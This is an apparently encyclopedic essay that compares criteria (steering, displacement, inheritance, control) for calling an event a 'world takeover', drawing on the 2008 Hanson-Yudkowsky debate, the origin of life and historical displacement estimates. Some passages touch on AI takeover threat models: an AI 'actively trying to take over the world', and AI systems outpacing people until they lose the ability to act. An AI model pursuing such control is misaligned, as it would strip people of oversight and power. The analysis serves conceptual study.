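# What Counts as Taking Over the World: Criteria for Agents and Lineages

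## The question and the terms it needs

People apply the phrase "taking over the world" to conquerors, religions, the human species, the first molecules that copied themselves and, in forecasts, artificial intelligence. These cases have little in common. An empire has rulers who give orders, whereas a molecule has no plans or subjects, though everything now alive may descend from it. Writers compare such events, often to judge how likely the next one is. The comparison requires a rule for which events count, but writers seldom state one.

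In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blog whether a single AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart had wanted since 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building better tools. If any small group could have pulled away from the rest of the world that way, it should have been his. But as Hanson (2008) observed in *Friendly Teams*, the team displaced almost nothing, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

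Yudkowsky asked in a comment what distinguished Engelbart from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", and added that he did not mean farming or industry. He did not name the two occasions. The first is clearly the appearance of the first molecule, or ring of molecules, to copy itself, which *The First World Takeover* (Yudkowsky, 2008) described four days later. The second is almost certainly the rise of the human brain. He wrote of "human brains taking over" in another comment that week, and *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats the first replicator as the precedent for what brains went on to do.

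Hanson replied with a link to an older post, *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), in which he had argued that the first holders of a new insight displace other people less as information becomes easier to share. This addressed who replaces whom, which was not quite what Yudkowsky had asked. Hanson listed about four turning points (animal brains, humans, farming and industry). Each began a new "growth mode", his term for a long period of roughly steady growth that ends in a switch to a much faster one. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard.

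A third count came from Tim Tyler, who writes on cultural evolution. When a reader wondered why Yudkowsky was dwelling on the origin of replicators, Tyler answered that anyone considering a world takeover should examine "the previous historical genetic takeovers", in the plural. A. G. Cairns-Smith used the term "genetic takeover" in a 1982 book to mean the replacement of one genetic material by another within evolving organisms. Tyler's undated essay *Memetic Takeover* suggests that early life probably passed through clays and several other materials before it reached RNA and then DNA. The Origin of Life's *Enumerating Genetic Takeovers*, also undated, treats the number of takeovers as an open question and states with fair confidence only that there was at least one.

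Yudkowsky's list and Tyler's have no event in common. The first replicator cannot have been a genetic takeover, since there was no earlier genetic material for it to replace, and human brains have not yet replaced DNA. The disagreement was mostly about what to count in the history rather than about what happened. Hanson wrote under Yudkowsky's post that he could not imagine they disagreed about anything important in it, except that he suspected life began before the Earth did. Yudkowsky said he had expected a difference over "interpretation or emphasis".

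### Lineages, agents and replicators

A *lineage* is a line of ancestors and descendants, whether of molecules, genes, organisms or populations. A woman, her daughter and her daughter's daughter form one, as does a strain of bacteria through a thousand divisions. A lineage can grow, branch or die out, but it doesn't make choices. An *agent* is something that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a state or an AI system. A king is an agent and his descendants are a lineage, and they may keep spreading across a continent for centuries after anyone last carried out his wishes.

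A *replicator* is anything that leaves copies of itself, with occasional errors that pass into later copies. A gene is the standard example. Tyler, following Richard Dawkins, would add songs, techniques and fashions, which people copy from one another.

*Natural selection* happens when replicators differ, the differences affect how many copies each one leaves, and the copies inherit the differences. Variants that leave more copies become more common, without anyone choosing them. *The First World Takeover* describes this as a search in which each faulty copy has a design close to the old one, better designs leave more copies, and faulty copies of those have designs close to theirs.

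A gene variant can also spread by luck, without giving its carriers any advantage. *Genetic drift* is change in how common a variant is through chance in reproduction. For example, a droplet might have room for ten bacteria, five carrying one version of a gene and five carrying another that works just as well. Each bacterium divides, and ten of the twenty offspring wash away at random. The survivors might split six to four, and the next round might leave them at seven to three or back at five each. Because nothing restores an even split, and a lost version can return only through a new mutation or a newcomer, the droplet eventually holds only one version.

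Biologists call that end point *fixation*: every member of the population carries copies of one variant. Selection can also carry a variant to fixation, usually faster. No rival copies remain after fixation, but we can't tell from fixation alone whether the winning variant was better than the others or just luckier. Anyone who wants to call the spread of a gene a takeover therefore has to decide whether spread by luck counts.

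### The parts of a takeover claim

The sentence "X took over the world" leaves out most of what a reader would need in order to check it.

The first question is who or what is supposed to have taken over the world. Yudkowsky initially credits the first replicator, then corrects himself and credits evolution, since few copies of the original molecule are still around. One could equally name the lineage, which includes every organism alive. The same event therefore has three possible subjects (a molecule, a process and a lineage), none of which is an agent.

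Whether a lineage or agent has taken over the world also depends on what it took. By mass, life has taken almost nothing, because the Earth's crust and magma far outweigh it, as Yudkowsky points out. The answer is different for energy. Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) credits the first multicellular lineage with coming to dominate the metabolism of life on Earth, "if not the mass". A reader objected that multicellular organisms dominate only the tiny fraction of life that humans find interesting to look at. Hanson and the reader could argue indefinitely unless they first agreed on what to measure. Other candidates are descendants and decisions. Markets are another, as in the thought experiment that set off the 2008 debate. Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that would "take over the world" once its costs fell so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. A firm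 could dominate markets in this way without displacing any army or parliament.

Taking over the world could mean taking all of it or only most of it. DNA has a monopoly among known cells, but Hanson described the UberTool case as taking over "most of the world", and the difference matters a good deal to anyone in the part left out. The meaning of "world" also varies. One commenter on *The First World Takeover* objected that living things have so far shaped, to some extent, the surface of a single planet. Yudkowsky's claim was about the fate of the distant stars, which he expected life to shape eventually, so he was counting a share that life does not yet have.

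Not every takeover has a loser. The first replicator had no other replicators to compete with, and the small groups who first settled Polynesia found nobody living there. Hanson writes that humans displaced chimps and farmers displaced hunters. Those takeovers did have losers, though chimpanzees and hunters still exist. If a writer doesn't say who lost ground, readers can mistake the filling of an empty space for a conquest.

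Cases that otherwise look alike can differ in duration. An army may hold a capital for a week, while the effects of the first replicating molecule, which is long gone, will on Yudkowsky's account last as long as the universe has a history. People rarely specify whether the winner must survive for its takeover to count.

The last issue is whether taking over the world requires intention. UberTool had a business plan, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* builds intention into its most extreme case, in which an AI or a set of AIs is "actively trying to take over the world". That describes an attempt, which may fail. If natural selection took over the world, it did so without trying. The ordinary sense of the phrase seems to allow both intended and unintended takeovers. In a forum thread titled *What do you imagine when you imagine taking over the world*, one answer is "concentration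 of control", open or hidden. Another, which requires no plot and possibly no winner, is that AI systems do so many things so fast that people can no longer follow events and lose the ability to act.

### Four criteria

Most uses of the phrase in this literature rely on one of four tests. The names below are this reference's own labels.

- *Steering criterion.* A takeover happens when the long-run future comes to depend on one source of optimisation, meaning one process or mind that searches among possibilities and makes some of them far likelier than chance would. Yudkowsky's count of two rests on this test.
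- *Displacement criterion.* The size of a takeover is the extent to which one lineage's descendants replace those of its rivals. This makes takeover a matter of degree, and it is what Hanson measured when he asked how much the first farmers and the first industrial peoples had gained.
- *Inheritance criterion.* A takeover happens when one medium of inheritance replaces another, as DNA is thought to have replaced RNA. Tyler's genetic takeovers are of this kind, and it makes no difference to them who has the most descendants or who gives the orders.
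- *Control criterion.* A takeover requires an agent, or agents acting together, to hold effective power over everyone else. A reader of *History of Transition Inequality* wanted something like this in place of Hanson's head counts, objecting that the inequalities that matter are "not of genetic or even memetic fitness but of power".

### An island with three winners

An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Three families, A, B and C, settle an empty island. Two centuries later, it has a thousand inhabitants. They trace descent only through mothers, so each belongs to exactly one family. Without such a rule, intermarriage would soon make nearly everyone a descendant of all three. Family A has 900 members, B has 60 and C has 40. Everyone speaks B's language, and the other two families' languages have died out. Family C commands the only army.

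By the displacement criterion, family A has won because it has 90% of the descendants. It doesn't matter that A's members take orders from C in a language they learned from B, or how A came to have so many descendants. Better land would explain the result, but so would a few generations in which A's mothers happened to have more daughters, by chance, as in the example of the droplet of bacteria.

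The control criterion picks out family C, which makes up 4% of the population. This result depends on the word "effective". If 900 farmers could starve the soldiers out by refusing to hand over the harvest, and everyone knew it, C would lack effective control and no longer meet the criterion, even with the same army and guns.

Family B wins by the inheritance criterion, but this is the loosest fit of the three. The case for B is that islanders use language to hand down everything else they teach, including laws and recipes. That medium has changed while the people carrying it are still mostly A's descendants, much as a genetic takeover changes the genetic material while the organisms go on living. A stricter reader could reply that all three families have always passed on their learning by speech, so no medium has replaced another. On that view, B's language is a successful *cultural variant*,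 a socially learned belief, skill or practice that competes with alternatives, and nobody on the island has taken over anything in the inheritance sense. It is hard to say how different two media must be before a switch between them counts, and this difficulty for the criterion recurs in larger cases.

These facts are not enough to apply the steering criterion. We would also need to know what the island's future depends on, which means asking how the coming centuries would go if each family in turn had never landed. Suppose C's army collects grain and guards the harbour, as any army on a small island would. If C had never come, another family would have raised much the same army and the future would look much the same, so C is not steering. Suppose also that B's language came with the island's only system of writing, and that written records later let the islanders make the charts and ships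 they use to settle a whole archipelago. Then much of the island's future depends on B, unless a daughter of family A would have invented writing anyway.

A census would quickly identify the winner by displacement, and a count of rifles would largely settle who has control. Steering may take centuries to judge, and even then the answer could be that the future depended on all three families together, or on an outside factor such as the weather.

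## Takeover as steering the future

Yudkowsky's *The First World Takeover* is the fullest attempt to judge a takeover by how it steers the future. He argues that the first replicator mattered, despite its tiny mass and lack of rivals, because it changed how the universe came to contain complicated things.

### Blind sampling and cumulative search

According to Yudkowsky, for about nine billion years after the Big Bang, how common a kind of object was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Helium atoms formed in large numbers, for example, and stars lasted a long time. Some stars burned longer than others, but they did not produce new stars that resembled them, so the odds of each kind of star forming stayed roughly the same.

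A lottery of this kind rarely produces anything intricate. Yudkowsky measures the improbability in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of random arrangements that would do as well. Forty bits means one arrangement in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, so someone who looked through a trillion random objects might expect to find one. A thousand bits means one in about 10^301, and random drawing would never produce such an arrangement in an observable universe of about 10^80 atoms.

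He concedes that the draws were not quite independent. Stars made planets more likely, and planets made pools of organic chemicals more likely. The first replicator may even have been a ring of chemicals in which each helped the next to form and the last happened to help the first. But when a star gives rise to a planet, no process has tested variations on the star and kept the better ones.

Yudkowsky then puts numbers on what copying adds. Suppose that the first replicator had a 10^-30 chance of forming and that it made 10^10 copies of itself. An observer picking objects at random, on every planet with tidal pools, would become ten billion times likelier to pick one:

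10^-30 × 10^10 = 10^-20

Both figures are invented, and he says he doesn't know whether ten billion copies is too many or too few for a tidal pool. But the point is that copying achieves little by itself. The pattern is still extremely rare, and any nearby mountain would outweigh all its copies.

The copies with errors were far more important, because a few of them replicated better than the original. Opening a lock with twenty dials of ten digits each by spinning all the dials at random takes about 10^20 attempts on average, since a near miss gives no information. If each dial clicks when it is right, the dials can be solved one at a time, in about ten attempts each, and the lock opens after about 200. Copying with errors is like the lock that clicks, because selection keeps each slight improvement while the search for the next one continues.

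Searching near a good replicator helps only if the designs close to it are better than designs picked at random. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky says the speed of a search depends on the quality of these nearby designs, the resources available, such as the number of organisms, and how much searching a given amount of resources allows. He guesses, without doing the mathematics, that evolution's speed rises only with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit. If so, going from a million organisms to a billion would speed up evolution only as much as going from a thousand to a million.

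This is part of why he discounts mass. Organisms happen to carry out the search, but in principle something much smaller could do it. He imagines a small device that calculates how well a pattern would replicate, records how much attention the pattern deserves, and tries nearby patterns in proportion. It would arrive at the same designs without filling a pool with copies.

Yudkowsky also imagines replacing the first few tons of primitive life with a few dozen modern cells, such as an alga, a bacterium, or perhaps a whole roundworm with its 302 neurons. Life would lose almost all its mass but leap forward by billions of years, because the search that produced the new cells took that long. He expects the mass to recover in a handful of doublings. Bacteria would need more like fifty or sixty, but at one doubling a day that would take only two months.

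A commenter objected that the roundworm would starve, since the swap removes everything it eats. The alga lives on light and would probably survive, and one survivor is enough for the argument. But the worm's case shows that a design is good only in certain surroundings, and over billions of years evolution has produced some of those surroundings as well as the designs.

### The molecule and the process

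Yudkowsky claims that without the first replicator, there would be no organisms, and nobody would ever do anything to the distant stars. Removing almost any other molecule from the pool would not change the sorts of things the universe ends up with. The replicator's takeover can't mean that it is common, because few copies of it survive, if any do.

That holds only if no other replicator would have come along. If such molecules form easily, another might have started evolution in the next pool a thousand years later. Yudkowsky thinks they must form very rarely, because otherwise life would be common among the stars. Several commenters doubted this step. Undetected life may exist elsewhere, or life may start often but almost never become intelligent. Either possibility would weaken the case for our particular molecule, though evolution would matter just as much.

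Yudkowsky's corrected claim avoids the problem by crediting evolution. A June 2008 essay reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection likewise dates the start of optimisation in the universe to the first process of natural selection, which it distinguishes from the first replicator.

Natural selection may not be able to take over anything, since it owns nothing, has nothing to gain and doesn't plan. *Life's Story Continues* explains that a change that would be useful after a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next couple. Populations can even evolve their way to extinction. Nothing in the tidal pool was trying to produce squirrels. Evolution has therefore never steered, if steering means picking a destination and heading for it.

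Yudkowsky's June essay defines optimisation as the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. This definition is less demanding, because nobody needs to have the target in mind. For natural selection, the target is efficient replication. He admits that this is an approximation, for people as well as for evolution, since neither has fully consistent preferences. On this definition a process can steer, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude processes from a criterion about the source of improbable results.

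### Why human brains count and farming does not

*Life's Story Continues* and *Surprised by Brains* both support the inference that human brains were the second takeover, though neither says so outright. Yudkowsky rules out the main alternatives and attributes to brains the features that made natural selection special.

He treats cells, DNA, sex and multicellular bodies as developments within evolution's search. Some made many new designs possible, and sex changed how the search worked by shuffling genes between lines of descent, but the search was still evolutionary. Brains grew more sophisticated for hundreds of millions of years before humans, and in his view "that didn't change the nature of evolution".

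The June essay explains that those earlier brains fall short because they lack generality and their products do not accumulate. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither could work out how to build what the other builds. What a cat learns over its life is lost when it dies. Human brains can design almost anything, and through language and writing each generation starts from what the last one knew. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, whereas natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex design from scratch.

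*Surprised by Brains* presents the case as an argument between two observers who have never seen intelligence. The Believer predicts that brains will design complex machines perhaps a thousand times faster than evolution does. The Skeptic replies that hominids have so far produced only hand axes, which hardly compare with a dividing cell. The Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer answers that ideas can build on one another during the many generations that better brains would take to evolve, and that explaining these ideas to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contributions would be worth. The Believer concludes that "the future belongs to ideas", which is very close to saying that the search for better designs has moved from genes to ideas.

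In a comment preserved by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky says the dawn of life is the only event he would compare in size with the arrival of an AI that improves itself. Human brains are apparently still on his list of takeovers, but as a smaller one.

Farming fails because its effect on the search was indirect. Yudkowsky says it hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. When Hanson pressed him, he reconstructed its importance as a chain of consequences. People who already had language and foresight noticed that seeds grow into plants, which didn't in itself change how anyone thinks. Some regions then went from well-fed hunters to a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, which meant more brains, each perhaps working slightly worse. Later, tax collectors took the farmers' surpluses, and governments, cities and lifelong specialists followed. Yudkowsky suspects that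 one specialist contributes more to a subject than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. Farming also led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and so to writing. He concedes that farming was a watershed, but he objects to counting it alongside the origin of the human mind, because its main contribution was to give human minds more to work with.

Hanson thought it implausible that writing was the main reason growth rates rose by two orders of magnitude around the time of farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for agriculture. He also objected that the arrival of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's scheme appeared to make the arrival of humans by far the largest change.

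Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of the search. For example, selection might find a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. It may replace the old kind entirely, yet the same territory will support fewer wolves. The example is good, but Hanson's reply is hard to dismiss. He said that if the abstractions don't connect with the historical record, Yudkowsky needs other data to connect them with. Yudkowsky offered only broad qualitative judgements, and it is difficult to see how anyone would measure the speed of a search across both genes and ideas.

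Yudkowsky's own examples show how much his count of two takeovers depends on distinguishing new optimisers from improvements to existing ones. In *Life's Story Continues* he calls it a matter of taste whether cells altered the way evolution searches. He says his abstractions are already breaking down when he reaches DNA, which widened the range of designs and stored information more faithfully. He dismisses the first complex single cells with "Meh, so what", but a commenter replied that their mitochondria had supplied the energy for much larger genomes, which gave evolution far more to explore. Yudkowsky can still reasonably say that all of these improved an existing optimiser while human brains were a new one, but a reader who cared more about large improvements to the search could count four or five takeovers from the same history.

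### Steering and mere dependence

The future also depends on countless events that nobody would call takeovers. Everyone alive owes their existence to the exact moments at which their ancestors conceived children, and a barking dog could have changed many of those moments. Suppose a boulder sheltered the tidal pool from a flood on the day the first replicator formed. Then everything that depends on the replicator also depends on the boulder, but the boulder didn't take over the world.

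*The First World Takeover* does not deal with such cases, but Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation suggests an answer. In the June essay he imagines jumbling a car's parts, or its atoms, at random. The result would almost never be something you could travel in, so whoever built the car hit a very small target. A good mechanic would still have hit it under different circumstances, for example by finding another bolt if one had been missing.

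By contrast, if the dog barks a minute later, different people are born, but the bark doesn't push them towards any standard. When something is steering, the outcome stays within a narrow range even if the starting point or the route changes. If bacteria are put in a hotter spring or a saltier pool and survive, selection tends to produce bacteria that replicate well there. To identify steering, we therefore need to ask whether the results would still cluster around the target under many different conditions.

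We also have to specify the target without looking at the result. Any exact arrangement of pebbles on a beach is extremely improbable, so if we could choose the target after seeing the pebbles, we could call the waves powerful optimisers.

Yudkowsky conflates dependence with steering when he writes that a handful of atoms "seized the reins of Destiny". The future depended on the molecule, as it did on the boulder, but evolution did the steering. The better evolution is at reaching efficient replicators from any starting point, the less it matters which molecule it started from. His correction in favour of evolution is more defensible. The molecule still has a stronger claim than the boulder, because errors in its copies were the first steps of the search, while the boulder only made them possible. The same reasoning answers the Skeptic in *Surprised by Brains*, who says that hominids would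 die within a week without plants to eat, since this shows only that human designs depend on plants, not that plants do the designing.

A harder problem is that efficient replication is a very loose target. Bacteria, oaks and squirrels all meet it, and meeting it doesn't determine whether any organism will reach another star, which is the part of the future that Yudkowsky's claim is about. Evolution may have been bound to produce good replicators but have produced one that builds rockets only by luck. In that case evolution affects the fate of the stars by accident, much as a barking dog might affect a family tree. One commenter thought that life without an intelligent species would probably not have outlasted its sun. If that is right, the first takeover reaches beyond the Earth only because of the second, so the two events on Yudkowsky's list are less separate than they look.

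Human brains have much more definite targets, but many of them. Two armies may each plan brilliantly and still produce a war whose outcome neither wanted. Billions of people with conflicting aims are one source of optimisation only in the sense that they share a stock of ideas that no other species contributes to. The criterion therefore counts them only if "one source" means one kind of search rather than one set of goals.

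### Objections from the original comments

Yudkowsky wrote that nothing else in the universe "was even trying" when the first replicator appeared. A commenter called this a mistake, because lifeless processes optimise too. Lightning follows a short path to the ground, drainage channels follow short routes from the hills to the sea, and cracks spread through the weakest part of a material. The commenter seems to be right by Yudkowsky's own definition, since a river's route is far shorter than a random line across the map.

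The river example shows that "no optimization whatsoever", Yudkowsky's description of the universe before life, is too strong, but it does less damage to his conclusion. Rivers only find routes downhill, so they lack the generality that he also denied to bees. They do accumulate something, because yesterday's channel guides today's water. But a river doesn't pass its channel on to other rivers, and when it dries up the improvement goes no further, as with the cat. The steering criterion therefore needs to specify a general search whose results build up over time.

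Another commenter thought that the emphasis on search left out what the search was for. A brain that arose by chance and searched only for good chess strategies would not have mattered, however well it searched. Natural selection found patterns that survive and copy themselves, and whatever finds such patterns tends to spread. This is a good point, and it means that the power to search is not enough. The results must also have lasting effects on the world before the future can depend on them.

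Another objection is that the origin of life may be a poor guide to the next great change. One reader took Yudkowsky to be arguing that this change will also start somewhere obscure and displace whatever our present models describe. The reader agreed that no one could have predicted the first replicator from earlier trends, but said that Hanson already had a model of the coming transition, in which people learn to run copies of human brains on computers. If that model is any good, our situation is unlike the one before life began.

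Another commenter expected Yudkowsky to answer that earlier trends never involved an intelligence modifying itself, whether programmers wrote it or copied it from a brain. That would be a reason to distrust Hanson's model, but it depends little on the comparison with the first replicator in a tidal pool. Yudkowsky claimed little for that comparison. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, he wrote that the arrival of AI would not be like the arrival of human intelligence, and that his main purpose was to stop readers from rejecting an idea because it sounds absurd. The example of the first replicator can serve that purpose, since a squirrel would have sounded absurd to anyone who had seen only stars.

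## Takeover as displacing rivals' descendants

The displacement criterion only requires comparing shares of descendants before and after a great change, not deciding what steered the future. Hanson applied it in two posts on consecutive days in June 2008, five months before his debate with Yudkowsky. *History of Transition Inequality* collects estimates of how much the earliest adopters of each new way of life gained at others' expense, and finds that they gained less each time. *Outside View of Singularity* tries to explain the decline.

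### Growth modes

Hanson distinguishes growth modes by how long some quantity takes to double. He gives the clearest account in *Economics of the Singularity*, an article of the same year for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Over roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, the number of our ancestors rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every 250,000 years. Once people farmed, their numbers doubled about every 900 years, and since the industrial revolution world output has doubled about every 15 years. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry took a few centuries, each much less time than a single doubling under the old mode. Fire, writing and computers didn't start new growth modes, because none of them changed the long-run growth rate in this way.

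Hanson's estimates of displacement line up roughly as follows with the four transitions in *Outside View of Singularity*.

| Transition | Rough date | Doubling time afterwards | What the first movers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million years ago | 30 million years (largest brain size) | A tiny lineage of multicellular organisms came to dominate life's metabolism |
| Humans | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years (population) | Later waves out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones |
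| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years (population) | Invading farmers supplied about 20–50% of the later population |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years (world output) | Western Europeans of 1500 multiplied their share of descendants by less than 2.5 |

What doubles changes from row to row, from the largest brains on Earth to people and then to goods, and Hanson calls the oldest entries very speculative. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, replaces animal brains with natural selection, because natural selection raised the rate of innovation from basically zero. That brings him closer to Yudkowsky, since both lists now start with evolution and go on to what human minds made possible. But Hanson still gives farming and industry the same standing as evolution and human minds.

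### What the first movers gained

Hanson calls the inequality that multicellular life produced huge, which is fair if a tiny lineage came to account for much of the energy that living things use. But this first case in his history of displacement displaced rather little. Single-celled organisms are still everywhere, including in our guts, and the newcomers mostly lived in ways that no single cell could. The reader who objected to the claim that multicellular life became dominant had a point, since bacteria vastly outnumber multicellular organisms.

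Humans fit the word better. Hanson doesn't claim to know what the key innovation in the human brain was, or how large a group first had it. But he cites bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand people gave rise to everyone now alive, and successive migrations out of Africa. He adds that groups of about seventy people colonised the empty lands of Polynesia and the New World.

A bottleneck is weak evidence that the survivors had any advantage, because chance alone ends most lineages. *Natural Genocide*, which Hanson posted on Overcoming Bias shortly before the other two, models this with a "lineage swap". Divide a population into halves, pick one half at random, remove half of its members, and fill the gap with copies of individuals from the other half. A lineage that lives entirely in the unlucky half shrinks to half its size. One that lives entirely in the lucky half grows to one and a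 half times its size. The average stays the same, but a lineage that goes through one swap of each kind ends up smaller:

1/2 × 3/2 = 3/4

Real lineages usually have members on both sides, so Hanson assumes a weaker effect. Under that assumption, the typical lineage loses half its members about every ten swaps, so a lineage of a thousand has about one member left after a hundred swaps.

Population growth can make up for this. If a population doubles in fewer than ten swaps, the typical lineage at least holds its numbers. Hunter-gatherer populations grew so slowly that dozens of swaps could happen in the time one doubling took, and most of their lineages died out. Farming lineages that suffered less than one swap a century were likely to survive indefinitely. Anyone claiming that a better brain or crop took over the world therefore has to show more displacement than luck alone would have produced.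 Hanson says he is looking for this "extra inequality", but his evidence on early humans doesn't separate it from the inequality produced by luck.

According to Hanson, about 20–50% of the population in Europe, Africa and Bali after the transition to farming came from invading farmers, and the rest came from the previous inhabitants. Geneticists can now test this figure with ancient DNA. He thinks the locals survived because they adapted the invaders' techniques fast enough.

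The estimate for industry needs more care. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and about 4% when Hanson wrote. By a count of residents, then, the pioneers of industry lost more than three-quarters of their share. Hanson counts descendants instead, wherever they live, and thinks it unlikely that more than half of humanity descends from the Western Europeans of 1500. He concludes that they gained less than a factor of 2.5, but his own inputs give a slightly higher limit:

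0.50 / 0.18 ≈ 2.8

He would have gotten 2.5 if he had rounded 18% up to 20%, or if he had thought that only 45% of people today have such ancestors. The difference is too small to weaken his argument.

It matters more that he calls 2.5 a "relative" factor. The calculation above compares Western Europeans with the whole world, themselves included. If we compare them only with outsiders, whose share fell from 82% to 50%, the limit rises to about 4.6. But the world's population grew from roughly 450 million in 1500 to 6.7 billion in 2008, so on Hanson's assumptions the number of people with no Western European ancestors grew about ninefold. Few people would say this group was displaced, even though its share fell.

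### How the choice of measure changes the result

Hanson says that Western Europeans gained more "in GDP terms" but gives no number. Suppose that they were about as rich as everyone else in 1500, so that 18% of the people produced 18% of the output, and that half of humanity now descends from them and earns twice as much per head as the other half. The descendants would then produce two-thirds of world output, so their share of output would have grown by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.8 for their share of population. The people who still live in Western Europe, however, are only 4% of world population and would need 4.5 times the average income just to keep 18% of output.

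The gain is far larger when measured in land. Western Europe covers roughly 3% of the world's land. Its emigrants and their descendants founded most of the states in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, and adding these brings the total to more than a third, about twelve times as much. Unlike population or output, the amount of land hardly grows, so most of what the settlers gained came from other people. People who call European expansion a takeover probably have land or rule in mind, not the number of descendants.

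Descent is also hard to count. Twenty generations back, a family tree has about a million places in it. A person with one Western European among them counts as a descendant of Western Europeans and may also descend from the Aztecs, so the shares of different peoples can add up to far more than 100%. The invented islanders avoided this problem by tracing descent only through mothers. Another solution would be to count people in proportion to their ancestry, so that someone with a quarter Western European ancestry adds a quarter of a person to Western Europe's total. Western Europe's measured gain would then be smaller.

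Hanson also uses different measures for farming and industry, reporting the winners' final share for farming and the factor by which their share grew for industry. If we compare final shares, there is no decline, because the farmers' 20–50% is no higher than the 50% limit for Western Europeans. There is a decline if we compare gains, since farming started with very few people. For example, if the invading farmers began as 1% of a region's population, they multiplied their share by 20 to 50. But the size of the drop from farming to industry depends on the farmers' starting share, which Hanson doesn't give.

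A group's starting share also limits how much it can gain. A group that starts with 18% of the world's population can't multiply its share by more than about 5.6, even if it wipes out everyone else. Seventy people in a world of 4 million could multiply theirs by more than 50,000. Some of the decline may therefore come from treating half a continent as the first mover in industry, when the Industrial Revolution began in Britain.

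### Why the gains may have shrunk

Hanson's posts offer an answer to that last worry. He says Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained substantially on outsiders. He takes this as a sign of interdependence. Regions that rely on one another rise together, and as the interdependent area grows, small groups find it harder to displace others. His post *Friendliness Factors*, included in his collection with Yudkowsky, applies the same idea to companies. When firms need inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too. On this view he was right to start from 18%, because no smaller group kept the advantage to itself.

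But interdependence protects people only while others still need them. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* observed that farming put nobody out of work, and that workers displaced by industry could move to other parts of the economy. Sharing an economy with the winner would protect people much less if they had no other work to move into.

Hanson's main explanation in *Friendliness Factors* is the spread of information. An animal with better eyes can't teach its neighbours to grow them, so the improvement becomes common only as that animal's descendants displace theirs. A hunter, by contrast, can take up farming after watching a farmer. The post lists what widens or narrows the gap between the best competitor and the rest. Leaks of information narrow it, and shared standards narrow it further by making the leaks more useful, just as a blacksmith learns more from a glimpse into a rival's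 workshop if both use the same tools.

He contrasts the start of life with farming and industry, where success varied much less among competitors. "Our form of life", he writes, "seems to have eliminated all trace of any other forms on Earth". This is the most complete displacement in his account and the hardest to confirm, because if the rivals left no trace, the evidence would look the same as if they had never existed.

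In his 2022 post, Hanson goes further and credits all four jumps in growth to better ways of spreading innovations rather than creating them. If he is right, this helps explain why displacement faded. Natural selection spread improvements through reproduction, so one lineage had to outbreed another, whereas culture let people copy behaviour they had seen. He thinks farming plausibly led to a connected network of long-distance travel, trade and conquest. For industry, he favours the rise of science, in which distant experts shared techniques through mathematics and Latin. He is less sure of these recent causes than of the older ones. A reader replied that natural selection and culture also create new variants in the act of copying, so better spreading can't be the whole explanation. Conquest also complicates Hanson's case, because conquerors can spread a technique by removing the people who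 lack it.

Information also won't necessarily keep getting harder to keep secret. The commenter who raised the question of jobs pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide because others can inspect the results and work backwards, whereas an owner can keep software on a private server.

Hanson's remaining explanation is that each doubling now contains fewer generations. At 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters and 36 among farmers, and it takes less than one today. Suppose first movers always keep their lead for a tenth of a doubling and during that time leave 1% more surviving children per generation than everyone else. Among hunters, the lead lasts a thousand generations and multiplies the first movers' numbers relative to everyone else's by about 21,000. Among farmers, it lasts fewer than four generations and raises their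 relative numbers by about 4%. In an industrial economy, it lasts eighteen months, which is too short to raise a child.

Wealth and number of descendants diverge for the same reason. A factory can double its output within a few years, but its owner's children grow up no faster than children did in the past. Hanson concedes that this explanation is sensitive to changes in generation times, but he considers the trends towards interdependence and shared information relatively robust.

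Hanson's article for IEEE Spectrum describes a world in which that sensitivity matters. If engineers could run copies of human brains on computers, they could produce a new worker as quickly as they copy a file. Investors would copy the most productive minds, and Hanson expects "large first-mover advantages and winner-take-all effects", perhaps with trillions of copies of a few docile people. Yet in *Outside View of Singularity*, from the same year, he expects only moderate inequality from the next transition. He could reconcile the two by saying that the copies would work for many different owners, so that no firm or country pulled far ahead. But judged by their number of descendants, those few people would have taken over the world more thoroughly than any farmer or industrialist.

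### Takeover as a matter of degree

In his June 2008 posts, Hanson never says how much displacement makes a takeover, and his claim about a trend doesn't require him to. Counting takeovers does require a threshold, and the count varies considerably with the one chosen. If no descendants of rivals may remain, only our form of life qualifies, provided it had rivals. A threshold of nine-tenths probably adds the later migrants out of Africa. At one-half, the farmers qualify only if the true figure is at the very top of Hanson's range for them, and the Western Europeans only if it equals his upper limit. If doubling one's share is enough, the farmers almost certainly qualify and the Western Europeans may.

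Any threshold below 100 percent is hard to defend. Nothing special happens to a lineage when it passes half of a population, for example. Extinction is different, because a rival lineage may recover as long as a few members survive. It therefore seems reasonable to reserve "takeover" for complete replacement when descendants are the measure, and otherwise to give the number. "Farmers replaced a third of the population" is more informative and less open to dispute than "farmers took over".

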